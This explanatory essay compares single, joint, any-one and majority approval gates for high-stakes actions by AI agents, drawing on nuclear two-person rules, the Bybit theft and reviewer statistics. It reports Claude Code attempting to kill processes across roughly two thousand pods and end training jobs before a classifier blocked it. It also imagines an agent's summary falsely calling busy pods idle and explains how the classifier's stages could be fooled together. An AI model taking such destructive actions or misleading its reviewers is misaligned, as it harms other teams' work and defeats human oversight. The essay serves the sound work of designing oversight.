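# One approver or several for high-stakes AI actions

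## What are the ways to approve an AI system's action?

AI agents are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own. They run commands, edit files, send messages and make payments, and some of these actions are irreversible. The people who deploy an agent therefore often add an approval gate, a point where the agent must wait for permission before it acts. Permission can come from one person, another AI model, or a group of either. Nuclear forces, hospitals and software companies have long asked for a second person on certain decisions, in the hope that one will catch what the other misses. However, people may look less carefully when they know that someone else is looking too.

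Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one request that reached an approval check. Claude Code is a programming agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models. In a long session inside the company, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, which are small groups of running programs that a computing cluster starts and stops as a unit. It also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs in progress on hundreds of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. An automated classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks the agent's actions, flagged the commands before they ran.

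### Which actions wait at a gate

Most of an agent's actions never reach an approval step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sorts actions into three tiers. Reading, searching and calculating go ahead freely. Actions that have some impact but that the user can still reverse go ahead with a notice. Irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as deleting data or sending money, wait for explicit approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes a similar scheme based on rules. Some actions are always refused, some are always allowed, and a human decides on the rest. It sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. The process kill is hard to undo and could do a lot of damage, so it should wait for a human under either scheme.

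Sources disagree about which actions are recoverable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* treats sending an email as recoverable, so a notice is enough. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, treats sending communications as irreversible and recommends human approval. IMDA seems right, since the sender can't take back a message once the recipient has read it.

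Requiring approval for every action can lead to approval fatigue, where people who face too many requests start to click "approve" by reflex. Claude Code users approve nearly all the permission prompts they see. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests that if users always approve some type of action, the system might stop asking about it. This is risky because an unbroken run of approvals can mean either that the action is safe or that nobody is reading the requests. IMDA treats a very low refusal rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping.

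### Four designs and one request

Suppose the request to kill the processes now goes to three engineers for approval. Two of them think it is a routine clean-up of leftover processes. The third notices that some of the pods belong to another team's training run, and objects. The design of the approval gate determines what happens next.

When two of three reviewers approve a command and one objects, the approval rule determines whether it runs. With a single approver, one person or model decides alone, so the outcome depends on which of the three has the job. Joint approval requires every reviewer to agree, so the one objection stops the command. Any-one approval requires permission from only one reviewer, so the command runs despite the objection. Majority approval requires more than half of the reviewers, so two out of three is enough for the command to run.

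| Design | Nobody objects | One of three objects | Two of three object | All three object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single approver | Runs | Depends on who decides | Depends on who decides | Stops |
| Joint approval | Runs | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Any-one approval | Runs | Runs | Runs | Stops |
| Majority approval | Runs | Runs | Stops | Stops |

"Committee" can mean any of the last three designs, so "let a committee approve it" is very vague advice. With only two reviewers, majority approval is the same as joint approval, because both must approve to form a majority.

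The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985) worked out the theory of these designs in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, for organisations that must accept or reject projects. Their "hierarchy" is joint approval and their "polyarchy" is any-one approval. Their "committee" accepts a project when at least *k* of its *n* members approve, so *k* = *n* gives joint approval, *k* = 1 gives any-one approval, and majority approval lies between. With two reviewers, they observed, the designs give different results only when the reviewers disagree. One approval should therefore suffice if the requests that divide the reviewers are worth granting on average, and one objection should block them if they are not. Letting one objection block the request seems right for a command that might destroy weeks of other people's computing to save somebody a tidy-up.

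Working systems use all of these designs, usually with complications. The simplest form of joint approval is dual authorization, or two-person control. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in its catalogue of security controls as requiring two authorized people to approve a command before it can execute. Claude Code offers something similar for automated checks. Users can attach several "hooks", which are small programs or model prompts that inspect an action before it happens. According to Anthropic's guide, all matching hooks run and the most restrictive answer applies, so a single "deny" blocks the action.

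A hook that crashes usually lets the action proceed unless its owner has set it to block on failure, so the default is closer to requiring no objections than to requiring everyone's agreement. IMDA recommends the opposite, refusing the action when the approval system fails or the human supervisors can't be reached. This matters a lot for the process kill, because if silence counts as consent, a joint gate with two reviewers needs only one approval when the other reviewer is asleep.

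GitHub, the platform on which many programmers store and release software, offers a familiar example of any-one approval. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, a team can list up to six people or groups as reviewers for a release, and only one of them needs to approve it. An objection still has some force, because a rejection makes the release fail, according to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*. In effect, the first reviewer to respond decides, so an engineer who spots a problem a minute after a colleague's approval may be too late to stop the release.

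Designers also mix the types. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a voting rule for AI actions with a threshold for approvals, a threshold for rejections, and a veto for some reviewers. With five reviewers, for example, the rule might require three approvals to proceed and two rejections to refuse. If four reviewers approve the process kill and one objects, it goes ahead unless the objector holds a veto. If two approve, one ordinary reviewer objects and two reach no verdict, the request meets neither threshold and goes to a higher authority. A label such as "majority vote" would leave out the rejection threshold, the veto and the referral to a higher authority.

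### What a gate gets right and wrong, and in what order

A gate works well if it has a high catch rate and few false blocks. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that a reviewer or a group blocks. A false block is a harmless action that the gate refuses, such as a clean-up of pods that really were idle. Instead of the catch rate, engineers often report the share of harmful actions that get through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports this as a "false-negative rate", and reports the share of harmless actions blocked as a "false positive rate".

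Both measures matter because a gate that refuses everything has a perfect catch rate. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) describes how requiring more approvals in a group of fixed size lets through fewer bad projects but turns away more good ones. Joint approval therefore tends to produce more false blocks, and any-one approval more missed harms. False blocks can also cause harm. NIST warns organisations to consider the risk of dual authorization where public safety needs an immediate response, and killing a runaway process could be such a response.

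The order of the reviews is a separate choice. In parallel review, every reviewer examines every request. In sequential review, reviewers examine a request one at a time, stopping at the first refusal under joint approval or the first permission under any-one approval. Sah and Stiglitz point out that the two methods can share the same acceptance rule and still differ widely in cost, because sequential review avoids some of the reviews.

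People can also overestimate the protection they get from approvers that act in sequence. Anthropic describes the Claude Code classifier as having two stages. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, examines the action. A slower stage reconsiders the action only if the filter flags it, using step-by-step reasoning, and can clear it. An action is blocked only when both stages object, so this is any-one approval in sequence, even though "two-stage review" sounds like double protection. The slower stage is there to undo false blocks. It cannot catch anything the filter missed, and it sometimes releases a dangerous action that the filter flagged.

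Another choice is whether the second reviewer sees the first reviewer's result. A second check is blind if the reviewer makes it without seeing that result, and open (hospital studies say "primed") if the reviewer sees it first. Parallel review is easy to keep blind. Sequential review is harder, because the second reviewer can sometimes infer the first result just from receiving the request. For example, if the second engineer receives only the process kills that the first engineer approved, they can tell that a colleague approved each one, whether or not a name appears on it. To keep the check blind, the system would have to pass along some refused requests too.

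### Trusted in which sense?

People who prefer a single approver usually say a single *trusted* approver, and "trusted" has two meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry says a trustworthy person must be both competent and willing to do what others trust them to do. People discussing security tend to mean willingness, so a trusted overseer is an honest one who hasn't been bribed, has no private agenda and hasn't had their password stolen. Others mean an overseer who is competent and attentive. An overseer can meet one standard without the other, since a loyal engineer at the end of a night shift may approve the process kill without opening the list of pods, while a bribed engineer may read every line of the list and approve anyway.

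The two faults also have different signs. IMDA suggests that organisations track how often reviewers refuse and how long they take, since very quick answers may be a sign of fatigue or too much trust in the machine. To detect compromised oversight, it suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions deviate sharply from the norm.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller list of what an overseer needs: causal power (they can change what happens), epistemic access (they know enough about the situation), self-control (they can keep their attention on the task and act on their decision) and fitting intentions (they want to reduce the risk). An approval gate gives the overseer causal power, provided a refusal stops the action. Any of the other three can still be missing, and they correspond roughly to three ways approval fails. A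 second reviewer helps with each to a different degree.

The tired engineer makes an honest mistake by failing to notice that a command is harmful. Under joint approval, a second reviewer helps whenever they notice what the first one missed. Under any-one approval, adding a second reviewer makes this failure more likely, because the harmful command goes through if either reviewer isn't paying attention and approves it.

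A reviewer may also act in bad faith, like the bribed engineer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that designers may not be able to stop people with ill intentions from overseeing badly. Joint approval helps because a dishonest reviewer needs an accomplice, and NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the duty so that accomplices are harder to arrange. Any-one approval again increases the risk, because each added reviewer is another person an attacker could bribe or impersonate. But joint approval also lets one hostile reviewer block everything.

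In a shared deception, every reviewer is honest and attentive, but all of them rely on the same false information. Suppose the agent's summary falsely describes the two thousand pods as idle. Two engineers who read it will probably both approve, and so will five. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause, such as a false display, defeats several safeguards at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the number of checks provides little assurance by itself, since checks that share a model, a data source or a mistaken assumption may fail together. The effective number of reviewers is the number of independent reviewers who would provide as much information as the actual group, whose errors overlap. For the five engineers who read the same false summary, it may be barely more than one.

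When the same deception could fool every approver, adding more people helps only if they bring different information. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's own messages, so that those messages cannot mislead it into a bad decision. But the classifier's two stages receive the same input apart from a final instruction, so a misleading request from the start of the session could still fool both.

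### When company changes the reviewer

So far we have assumed that each reviewer's verdict is the same whether the reviewer works alone or with others. Sah and Stiglitz explicitly make this assumption in their model of committees, where a person's error rates do not change with the committee's design. The case against adding reviewers rests largely on rejecting this assumption, and it uses four terms from psychology.

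Vigilance is the care a reviewer gives each case, which researchers can measure by the time spent or the data inspected. Diffusion of responsibility means feeling less responsible because others could also act. Social loafing means putting less effort into a task when doing it with others than when doing it alone. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of checking it oneself.

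An engineer who receives the process kill after a classifier has passed it, and who knows that a colleague will review it next, could be subject to all of these at once. But the group's catch rate doesn't necessarily fall when each reviewer is less vigilant. Under joint approval, two engineers who each read a little less carefully may still block more harmful commands between them than one careful engineer would, though they may block fewer if each reads much less carefully.

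## What does the two-person rule protect against, and how does it fail?

The US two-person rule for nuclear weapons is probably the best-known form of joint approval. With few exceptions, nobody may be alone with an unprotected weapon, however trusted they are. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026), an order covering the plants where workers assemble and dismantle warheads, gives the aim as ensuring that "no lone individual has unrestricted access" to a nuclear explosive. The rule targets mistakes as well as sabotage, since a colleague is watching if a technician skips a step or tries to tamper with the weapon.

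The Air Force now promises less from the two-person rule than it used to. Its *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) said the rule would "make sure that a lone individual cannot" do anything wrong or unauthorized to a weapon. The replacement, *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), amended in 2022, says the rule is meant to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such acts. The newer wording is more accurate, since two people can miss the same thing or plot together. It also fits the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), which defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an undesired event, with no absolute assurance that it won't happen.

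### What each of the two must be able to do

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorized people during any operation with a nuclear weapon. Both must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures in the task at hand, so a second person who is merely present doesn't satisfy the two-person rule. The Department of the Air Force's policy directive *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (January 2026) still implements the manual.

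The Department of Energy sets five conditions for each member of a team. They must have passed a reliability programme, have authorized access to the area, understand the task technically, and know the safety and security requirements. They must also be in a position to detect a wrong act and do something about it. Much of this overlaps with Sterz and colleagues' list of what an overseer needs, but the Department uses screening where their list has good intentions.

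The screening is continuous, and it restricts who may work with whom. Under the Department of the Air Force's instruction, a person with only interim certification can join a team, but two such people can't form one. The guards who control entry to a restricted area can't pair up with someone inside it. The Department of Defense also bars anyone with access to "Sigma 14" information from two-person teams that could reach a weapon. Sigma 14 covers the weapons' vulnerabilities to deliberate unauthorized detonation, including ways to bypass their safeguards. Such a person might be very good at spotting sabotage, but the department evidently worries more about how dangerous they would be as a saboteur.

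The rule applies in areas called no-lone zones. The Air Force treats it as a violation if a lone person in such a zone had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, whether or not they touched anything. But a team member may use a lavatory inside the zone without an escort if they can't reach anything important from there. This standard makes the rule easier to enforce, because an inspector only has to establish what each person could have done. An organisation with an approval gate could apply the same standard by counting every time one engineer could have run a destructive command alone, even if nobody did.

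For the most delicate work, such as handling a weapon whose conventional explosive is exposed, the Department of Energy requires "person-to-person coverage". Lone individuals must stay about six feet away. Both members of the team must observe every operation and make sure it is authorized and done correctly, and each is responsible for the work's safety. This seems a sensible precaution against diffusion of responsibility, since neither person can treat safety as the other's job.

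The order also specifies who reads the instructions. Someone reads each step aloud, then the team performs it, then someone records that it is complete. One of the two workers may read the steps only if both can step away from the weapon during the reading. Otherwise a third person has to read, probably because nobody can read a page and watch a colleague's hands at the same time.

This is more demanding than a typical approval gate. The two technicians see the weapon itself and can stop the work at any moment, whereas an engineer approving the agent's request to kill a process sees the request and clicks once.

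### Two people, and few more

The nuclear rules discourage adding a third or fourth person to make an operation safer. Immediately before the two-person requirement, the Department of Defense's manual says that the number of people performing an operation "will be held to the minimum consistent with the operations performed". *DoD General Nuclear Weapon System Safety Rules* (1996) already placed the two rules together.

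The manual doesn't explain the limit, but the reason is fairly clear. Everyone who joins an operation gains access to the weapon, so each added person must also be watched. The third person, who reads the procedure aloud, is there because the task requires a reader. The number doesn't have to be two, though, since Russia's nuclear guard forces use a three-man rule.

The rule also has exceptions. Teams may deviate from it in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the weapon. The Air Force bars pilots with interim certification from flying single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, which implies that fully certified pilots may do so. Protection against a bad pilot then comes from screening, orders and the weapon's locks.

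Locks can also provide some of the protection that a second person would. During certain maintenance at missile sites, the Air Force lets one qualified person watch a door alone, provided that two combination locks secure it and nobody knows both combinations. In one version, the maintenance team also fixes a numbered seal to the door and confirms the number with someone off the site. That person can compare the number with a separate record, which protects against a team that has swapped the seal better than having more people watch the door would.

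The two-person rule may miss digital tampering with a weapon. Two people watching each other can notice when one reaches for the wrong cable, but they can't detect altered software that way. Before the 2024 version, the US safety standards for nuclear weapons had not changed in substance since 1960, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*. The 2024 version covers unauthorized actions "by physical or digital means".

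### One person gives the order

The two-person rule does not cover the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense names the president as the "sole authority" for their use. A president would normally consult advisers, but none of them has to agree.

The rules bar a technician from changing a part alone but don't stop the president from ordering a nuclear war alone. This is consistent with their purpose, which is to protect against *unauthorized* use. The department's definition of that includes a nuclear detonation that the president has not authorized, so a launch on the president's orders falls outside it, however reckless. The officers who receive the order check that it is genuine. They have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but a missile crew with minutes to act can do little to judge whether an order is legal, let alone wise.

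The usual case for joint approval applies to a nuclear first strike. A president could be drunk, ill, deluded or simply wrong, and the strike could not be undone. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed one version in *The President and the Bomb* (2018), in which the secretary of defense would certify before launch that the order really came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal.

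The main argument against requiring a second official to approve a president's nuclear launch order is that it could block a legitimate order. Under a missile attack, the president might have only minutes to decide, and the second official might be unreachable or dead. An enemy who knew that one official could stop retaliation would have a reason to kill, threaten or bribe that official, and might doubt that retaliation would come at all. Another objection is that it would be undemocratic for an unelected official to overrule an elected president on a matter of war.

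These objections are strong for retaliation but much weaker for a first strike, when the president usually has time to wait for a second person's answer. Requiring a second person's approval only for first use would avoid most of them, though the rule would still depend on officials whom the president appoints and can dismiss.

A second approver would also add little if both people relied on the same false warning of an attack.

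### Can more guards mean less security?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US regulators ordered nuclear power plants to strengthen security, and many people wanted more guards. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could leave a plant less secure. Engineers add spare parts on the assumption that one part doesn't affect another, but guards know about each other and change their behaviour.

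Sagan described three ways extra guards can backfire. The first is common-mode failure, in which one corrupt guard working for the attackers can defeat the whole force. Each new hire raises the chance of employing one. If 1% of recruits were corrupt, a force of ten would have about a 10% chance of including at least one, and a force of twenty about 18%.

The second is shirking, in which each guard does less because others are on duty. The third is overcompensation, in which people feel safer and so take bigger risks.

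Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, accepted that guards affect each other but doubted that the effects were strong enough to matter. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), he pointed out that Sagan's numerical illustration of shirking depends heavily on the assumption that each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by a fixed amount. If each new guard instead lowers colleagues' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the force eventually becomes less effective but never collapses. At 5%, the force quickly becomes almost fully effective as it grows and stays that way over a wide range of sizes.

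So a group can improve even when its members shirk. There was no public data on how strong the effect was among guards, and Bunn said that reasoning from first principles couldn't settle the question.

Bunn also described ways in which having more guards helps. Some guards at US plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. In a larger force, those guards might stand and fight. A larger force can also withstand a traitor more easily. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the defenders are in serious trouble, but the same loss would barely weaken a force of twenty. A very small force may not have enough people to run a two-man rule.

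Bunn added to Sagan's list of dangers. A plant that expands its guard force quickly may overwork its existing guards, rush background checks or hold down pay. Interviews from 2002 suggested that all three were happening at some plants.

Sagan's warning about insiders applies to approvers only under some designs. One bad guard can do harm directly because guards carry weapons and keys, but under joint approval a corrupt approver needs an accomplice. If 1% of approvers were corrupt, independently of each other, both approvers would be corrupt in one pair in 10,000. If either approver could approve an action alone, about 2% of pairs would include a corrupt approver who could approve a harmful action, so the warning applies in full. It also applies under joint approval if the job comes with passwords or access that an approver could misuse.

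Overcompensation is harder to counter, because it can increase harm even when approvers catch a larger share of harmful actions. Suppose a second approver raises the catch rate from 80% to 90%, which halves the share of harmful actions that get through. If the company then feels safe enough to give its agent powers that triple the number of harmful requests, the number of harmful actions that get through rises by half, but a company that measures only the catch rate would see an improvement.

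Bunn suggested gathering evidence from the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already stage. Bunn acknowledged that these tests have a weakness, because the guards know when one is under way and people are less likely to shirk when they know they are being tested.

### Two pilots and one identification

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters were patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq when they found two helicopters. The lead pilot flew past them and identified them as Hinds, Soviet-built attack helicopters that Iraq used. His wingman also flew past and reported seeing two helicopters. The fighters then shot down both helicopters, which were US Army Black Hawks, killing all 26 people on board.

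The lead pilot took the wingman's report as confirmation, but the wingman had confirmed only that there were two helicopters. The Air Force's accident investigation board found that the wingman had not positively identified them, had not told the lead this, and had let the attack continue. Each pilot had relied on the other's identification, so together they had made only one mistaken identification.

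The wingman's second check was open, because he had already heard the word "Hind". His reply was also ambiguous. It could have meant "I see two" or "I agree that they are Iraqi", and neither pilot clarified which. An approval button is ambiguous in the same way if one engineer clicks it to mean "I have checked these pods" and another to mean "I have no objection".

The pilots also failed the nuclear rule's test of competence, because they had little recent training in recognising helicopters. An electronic identification check had failed to mark the aircraft as friendly, and the pilots did not expect friendly helicopters in the area. The crew of a US radar plane supervising the zone had been in contact with the Black Hawks earlier but did not step in. Because so many things went wrong at once, it is hard to say how much a properly independent second look would have helped, though it would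 at least have given the lead pilot a reason to wait.

### Several signatures and one false screen

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. The stolen funds were in a wallet that required several people to sign each transaction, so no single employee could move the money.

The signers believed they were approving a routine transfer. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last to sign, said afterwards that their screens had shown the correct address. The thieves had falsified the display, and the transaction the signers approved gave away control of the wallet.

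Here the joint approval process worked as designed, in that every required person agreed and nobody had to bribe or impersonate any of them. It still failed to protect against the error because they all relied on the same false display, which is known as a common-mode failure.

The theft is weak evidence that the signers were careless, or that having colleagues made them careless, because a single careful signer could have been fooled by the same screen. A second source of information might have helped, such as a separate device that showed in plain words what the transaction would do. The Air Force uses a similar check when its team confirms a seal's number with someone off the site.

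We can't tell from the Black Hawk shootdown and the Bybit theft how often a second person helps. We hear about these cases because the checks failed. When a wingman recognizes friendly aircraft and stops an attack, it rarely makes the news.

### Will the second official refuse the bribe?

The calculation of one corrupt pair in 10,000 assumed that one approver's honesty does not affect the other's. Bribery experiments test that assumption. Under the four-eyes principle, many governments and companies require two officials to approve a decision, partly because a briber then has to win over both.

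Jan Schikora tested the two-person rule in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011), using a standard corruption game in which officials can profit from a bribe at other people's expense. Corruption increased when two people had to decide together. Schikora also analysed the messages that the pairs exchanged and found that arguments for making money tended to prevail over concern for the people the bribe would harm.

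Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi found something similar in *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015), using dice instead of bribes. One player rolled a die in private and reported the number. A second player heard the report, rolled in private and reported too. If the reported numbers matched, both players received that number in euros. Honest pairs would match about 17% of the time, but these pairs reported matches about 82% of the time, 48% more often than people who rolled and reported both numbers alone. Brazen lying became less common when the experimenters changed the payments so the two players no longer gained equally.

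This seriously undermines the idea that a second official automatically deters dishonesty. A colleague can discourage a lie, but can also make it easier to excuse, especially when both officials gain from it.

Still, the experiments leave out much of what makes collusion difficult in real life. Someone who proposes a crime to a colleague risks being reported, and then losing their career or going to prison. The players faced no such penalties, and nobody had screened them for reliability. The results apply best to two approvers who know each other well, work together every day and share a bonus for approving requests quickly, and less to approvers from different teams who can't predict who will review with them and gain nothing from saying yes.

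## How much should a second reviewer add on paper?

Corrupt partners, false screens and slack colleagues can each undo some of the benefit of a second approver. The following example shows how large that benefit would be without them. Suppose each reviewer catches 70% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones, and the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If all reviewers must approve an action, a harmful one gets past two of them only if both miss it, which happens 30% × 30% = 9% of the time, so the pair catches 91%. A third reviewer raises the catch rate to 97.3%.

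*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) uses the same three figures to show what double-checking could achieve in theory. But Cymek warns that people who check the same thing are rarely independent, because they usually know about each other.

### When two reviewers disagree

Out of 100 harmful actions, the two reviewers would both object to 49, both miss 9, and disagree about the other 42. The approval rule matters only for those 42. Requiring both reviewers to approve blocks all of them, so the pair catches 91%. If one approval is enough, all 42 run and the pair catches only 49%, far less than one reviewer would catch alone.

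If the pair tossed a coin over each disagreement, it would block half of the 42 and catch 70% overall, the same as one reviewer. *Are Two Better than One?* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 2017) gives the general result that a pair settling ties this way is right as often as its average member.

Sah and Stiglitz give a formula that covers all of these designs. If each of *n* reviewers independently approves an action with probability *p*, the chance that at least *k* of them approve it is

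Σ C(*n*, *j*) · *p*^*j* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* reviewers out of *n*. Here *p* is 0.3 for a harmful action and 0.95 for a harmless one. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the catch rate in the harmful case and the rate of false blocks in the harmless case. For joint approval the formula shrinks to 1 − *p*^*n*. Two reviewers then wrongly block 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of harmless actions.

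| Design | Catch rate | False blocks | Catch rate if one reviewer is corrupt and always approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single approver | 70% | 5% | 0% |
| Joint approval, two reviewers | 91% | 9.75% | 70% |
| Joint approval, three reviewers | 97.3% | 14.3% | 91% |
| Any-one approval, two reviewers | 49% | 0.25% | 0% |
| Any-one approval, three reviewers | 34.3% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Majority approval, three reviewers | 78.4% | 0.7% | 49% |

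Under joint approval, a corrupt reviewer adds no protection, but the others still catch what they would have caught without that reviewer. Majority approval is much more vulnerable. In a committee of three with one corrupt member, both honest reviewers must object to stop a harmful action, so the committee catches less than one honest reviewer would alone.

### How many false blocks is one catch worth?

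Joint approval nearly doubles the rate of false blocks, and because most requests are harmless, even a few percentage points add many false blocks. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 of them are harmful. A single approver catches 7 of the harmful requests and blocks about 50 harmless ones. A second reviewer catches about 2 more harmful requests and blocks another 47 harmless ones, or about 22 extra false blocks for each extra catch. A third reviewer catches fewer than one more harmful request on average and adds about 71 false blocks for each extra catch.

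Ignoring the time reviewers spend, a second reviewer is worth having whenever allowing a harmful action is more than 22 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. By that measure, a second reviewer is probably worth having before an AI kills somebody's training run, but probably not before it makes an edit that the user can undo in a minute.

The same reasoning appears in Sah and Stiglitz's model, where the best number of required approvals rises as the mix of proposals gets worse, either because harmful proposals are more common or because they do more damage. Majority approval is best in the model when reviewers are as likely to approve a bad proposal as to reject a good one and the average proposal is worth nothing. The reviewers in the example miss harmful actions much more often than they block harmless ones. If the expected damage from harmful actions also outweighs the expected benefit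 of harmless ones, the best rule in the model requires more than a majority.

Taking the reviews in sequence saves little under joint approval. The second reviewer can skip whatever the first one refused, but the first one approves nearly everything, so 1,000 requests still need about 1,943 reviews instead of 2,000. Under any-one approval, the second reviewer sees only the requests the first one refused, and the total falls to about 1,057. Joint approval, the design that offers real protection, therefore takes almost twice as much staff time as a single approver.

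### Condorcet's theorem

Sah and Stiglitz remark that an organisation could easily make perfect decisions if evaluating projects cost nothing. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a similar result in 1785. His jury theorem concerns majority votes between two options, one of which is correct. If every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, a larger (odd) number of voters is more likely to reach the right answer, and the chance of a correct majority approaches certainty as the number grows.

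If each reviewer catches 70% of harmful actions, majority approval catches 78.4% with three people, 83.7% with five and 92.2% with eleven. A majority vote needs eleven people to catch slightly more than two people do under joint approval. The eleven would almost never block a harmless action, but few organisations will ask eleven people to review a database command.

The theorem also assumes equal ability. When abilities differ, according to Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, each voter's ideal weight is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is now the chance of being right, and a majority of three beats its best member only if the other two have more combined weight than that member. Suppose an expert who catches 90% of harmful actions joins two colleagues who catch 70% each. Their majority catches 86.8%, so the expert would do better alone. Under joint approval, the same three people would catch 99.1%. This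 supports choosing one trusted approver over a majority vote, but not over a group in which the expert keeps a veto.

Condorcet's requirement that each voter be right more than half the time has to be applied to harmful actions alone. If only 1% of requests are harmful, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time but catches none of the harmful ones. If each of three reviewers catches 40% of harmful actions, majority approval catches only 35%, and adding more such reviewers lowers that further. Joint approval doesn't have this threshold, since two such reviewers would catch 64%.

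The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a secret ballot doesn't make voters independent. Voters who never speak to each other may still rely on the same witness, share the same training or sit in the same hot room. If one of them is wrong, it is more likely that the shared evidence is misleading and that the others are wrong too.

Considering each set of shared evidence separately can satisfy the theorem's independence condition but violate its competence condition. Among cases where the agent's summary falsely describes busy pods as idle, for example, the engineers' remaining errors might well be independent, but each engineer is probably wrong more often than right. The entry calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence.

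### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

A correlation, *r*, measures how far two reviewers' errors overlap. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always miss the same actions. If each reviewer has a miss rate *m*, the chance that both miss a harmful action is

*m*² + *r* · *m*(1 − *m*).

The first term is the chance that both reviewers miss if their misses are independent. If their misses overlapped completely, the chance would be *m*, which is higher by *m* − *m*², or *m*(1 − *m*). The correlation is the fraction of this difference that is added to the first term.

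If two reviewers each miss 30% of harmful actions and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5% of harmful actions, so the pair catches 80.5%. One reviewer would catch 70% and an independent pair 91%, so the correlation halves the benefit of adding the second reviewer. In general, when two equally good reviewers must both approve an action, a correlation of *r* removes the fraction *r* of the gain. The second reviewer catches 70% of all harmful actions, but only 35% of those the first one missed. The pair catches about as much as 1.4 independent reviewers would.

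Overlap has some benefits. If the reviewers' false alarms also correlate at 0.5, the pair blocks 7.4% of harmless actions instead of 9.75%. Under any-one approval, overlap raises the catch rate from 49% to 59.5% because the reviewers object to the same actions more often, though that is still worse than one reviewer.

With three reviewers, the correlation between each pair no longer determines how much they catch together. If each pair's correlation is 0.5, requiring all three to approve could catch anywhere from 80.5% to 91%. At the bottom of that range, whatever fools two reviewers also fools the third, so the third adds nothing. To know what a third reviewer would contribute, a company has to count how often all three fail together, not just how often pairs do.

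A common-mode failure limits the catch rate. Suppose 10% of harmful actions come with a false display that fools everyone, and each reviewer catches about 78% of the rest, or 70% overall. Two reviewers then catch 85.6%, three catch 89%, and no number of reviewers can catch more than 90%. The NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* states the general rule for engineered systems that redundancy can't bring the chance of failure below the chance of a common-cause failure. Once the catch rate is near its limit, spending money on a more trustworthy display will help more than adding another reviewer.

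Correlation can reduce the accuracy of a majority vote more. *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2026) uses a formula for majority accuracy when every pair of voters has the same correlation. If three reviewers each catch 70% of errors, the majority catches 78.4% when their judgments are independent, but only 65.8% at a correlation of 0.5. The majority does worse than one reviewer once the correlation passes one third. These figures depend on the simplifying assumption that correlations between pairs account for all the dependence in the group. The paper also models jurors who learn over time but drift towards agreement. With its baseline settings, juries of three or five end up less accurate than a single learner, and only juries of seven or more can do better.

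If every reviewer must approve an action, adding a reviewer can only add objections. The group will therefore catch at least as much as its best member would alone, even if the reviewers miss many of the same problems, unless someone starts checking less carefully.

### How careless can a pair afford to be?

Suppose working in a pair lowers each reviewer's catch rate from 70% to *c*. If their errors are independent, the pair still beats one reviewer working alone as long as (1 − *c*)² is less than 0.3, which means *c* must be above 1 − √0.3, or about 45%. For three reviewers, the threshold is 1 − ∛0.3, or about 33%. Each member of a pair can therefore lose more than a third of their catch rate, and each member of a trio more than half, before the group does worse than one person alone. If each partner's catch rate fell to 55%, for example, the pair would still catch about 80%.

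The better a single approver is, the less two reviewers can slacken before they do worse than that approver alone. If one person alone catches 90%, each member of a pair must catch at least 68% to match that. If one person catches 99%, each member must catch 90%, only about a tenth less. An organisation with an excellent approver therefore has more reason to worry about how a partner will affect that person. Under any-one approval, reviewers have no room to slacken. If one reviewer working alone catches 70%, each of two reviewers would have to improve to about 84% to match that.

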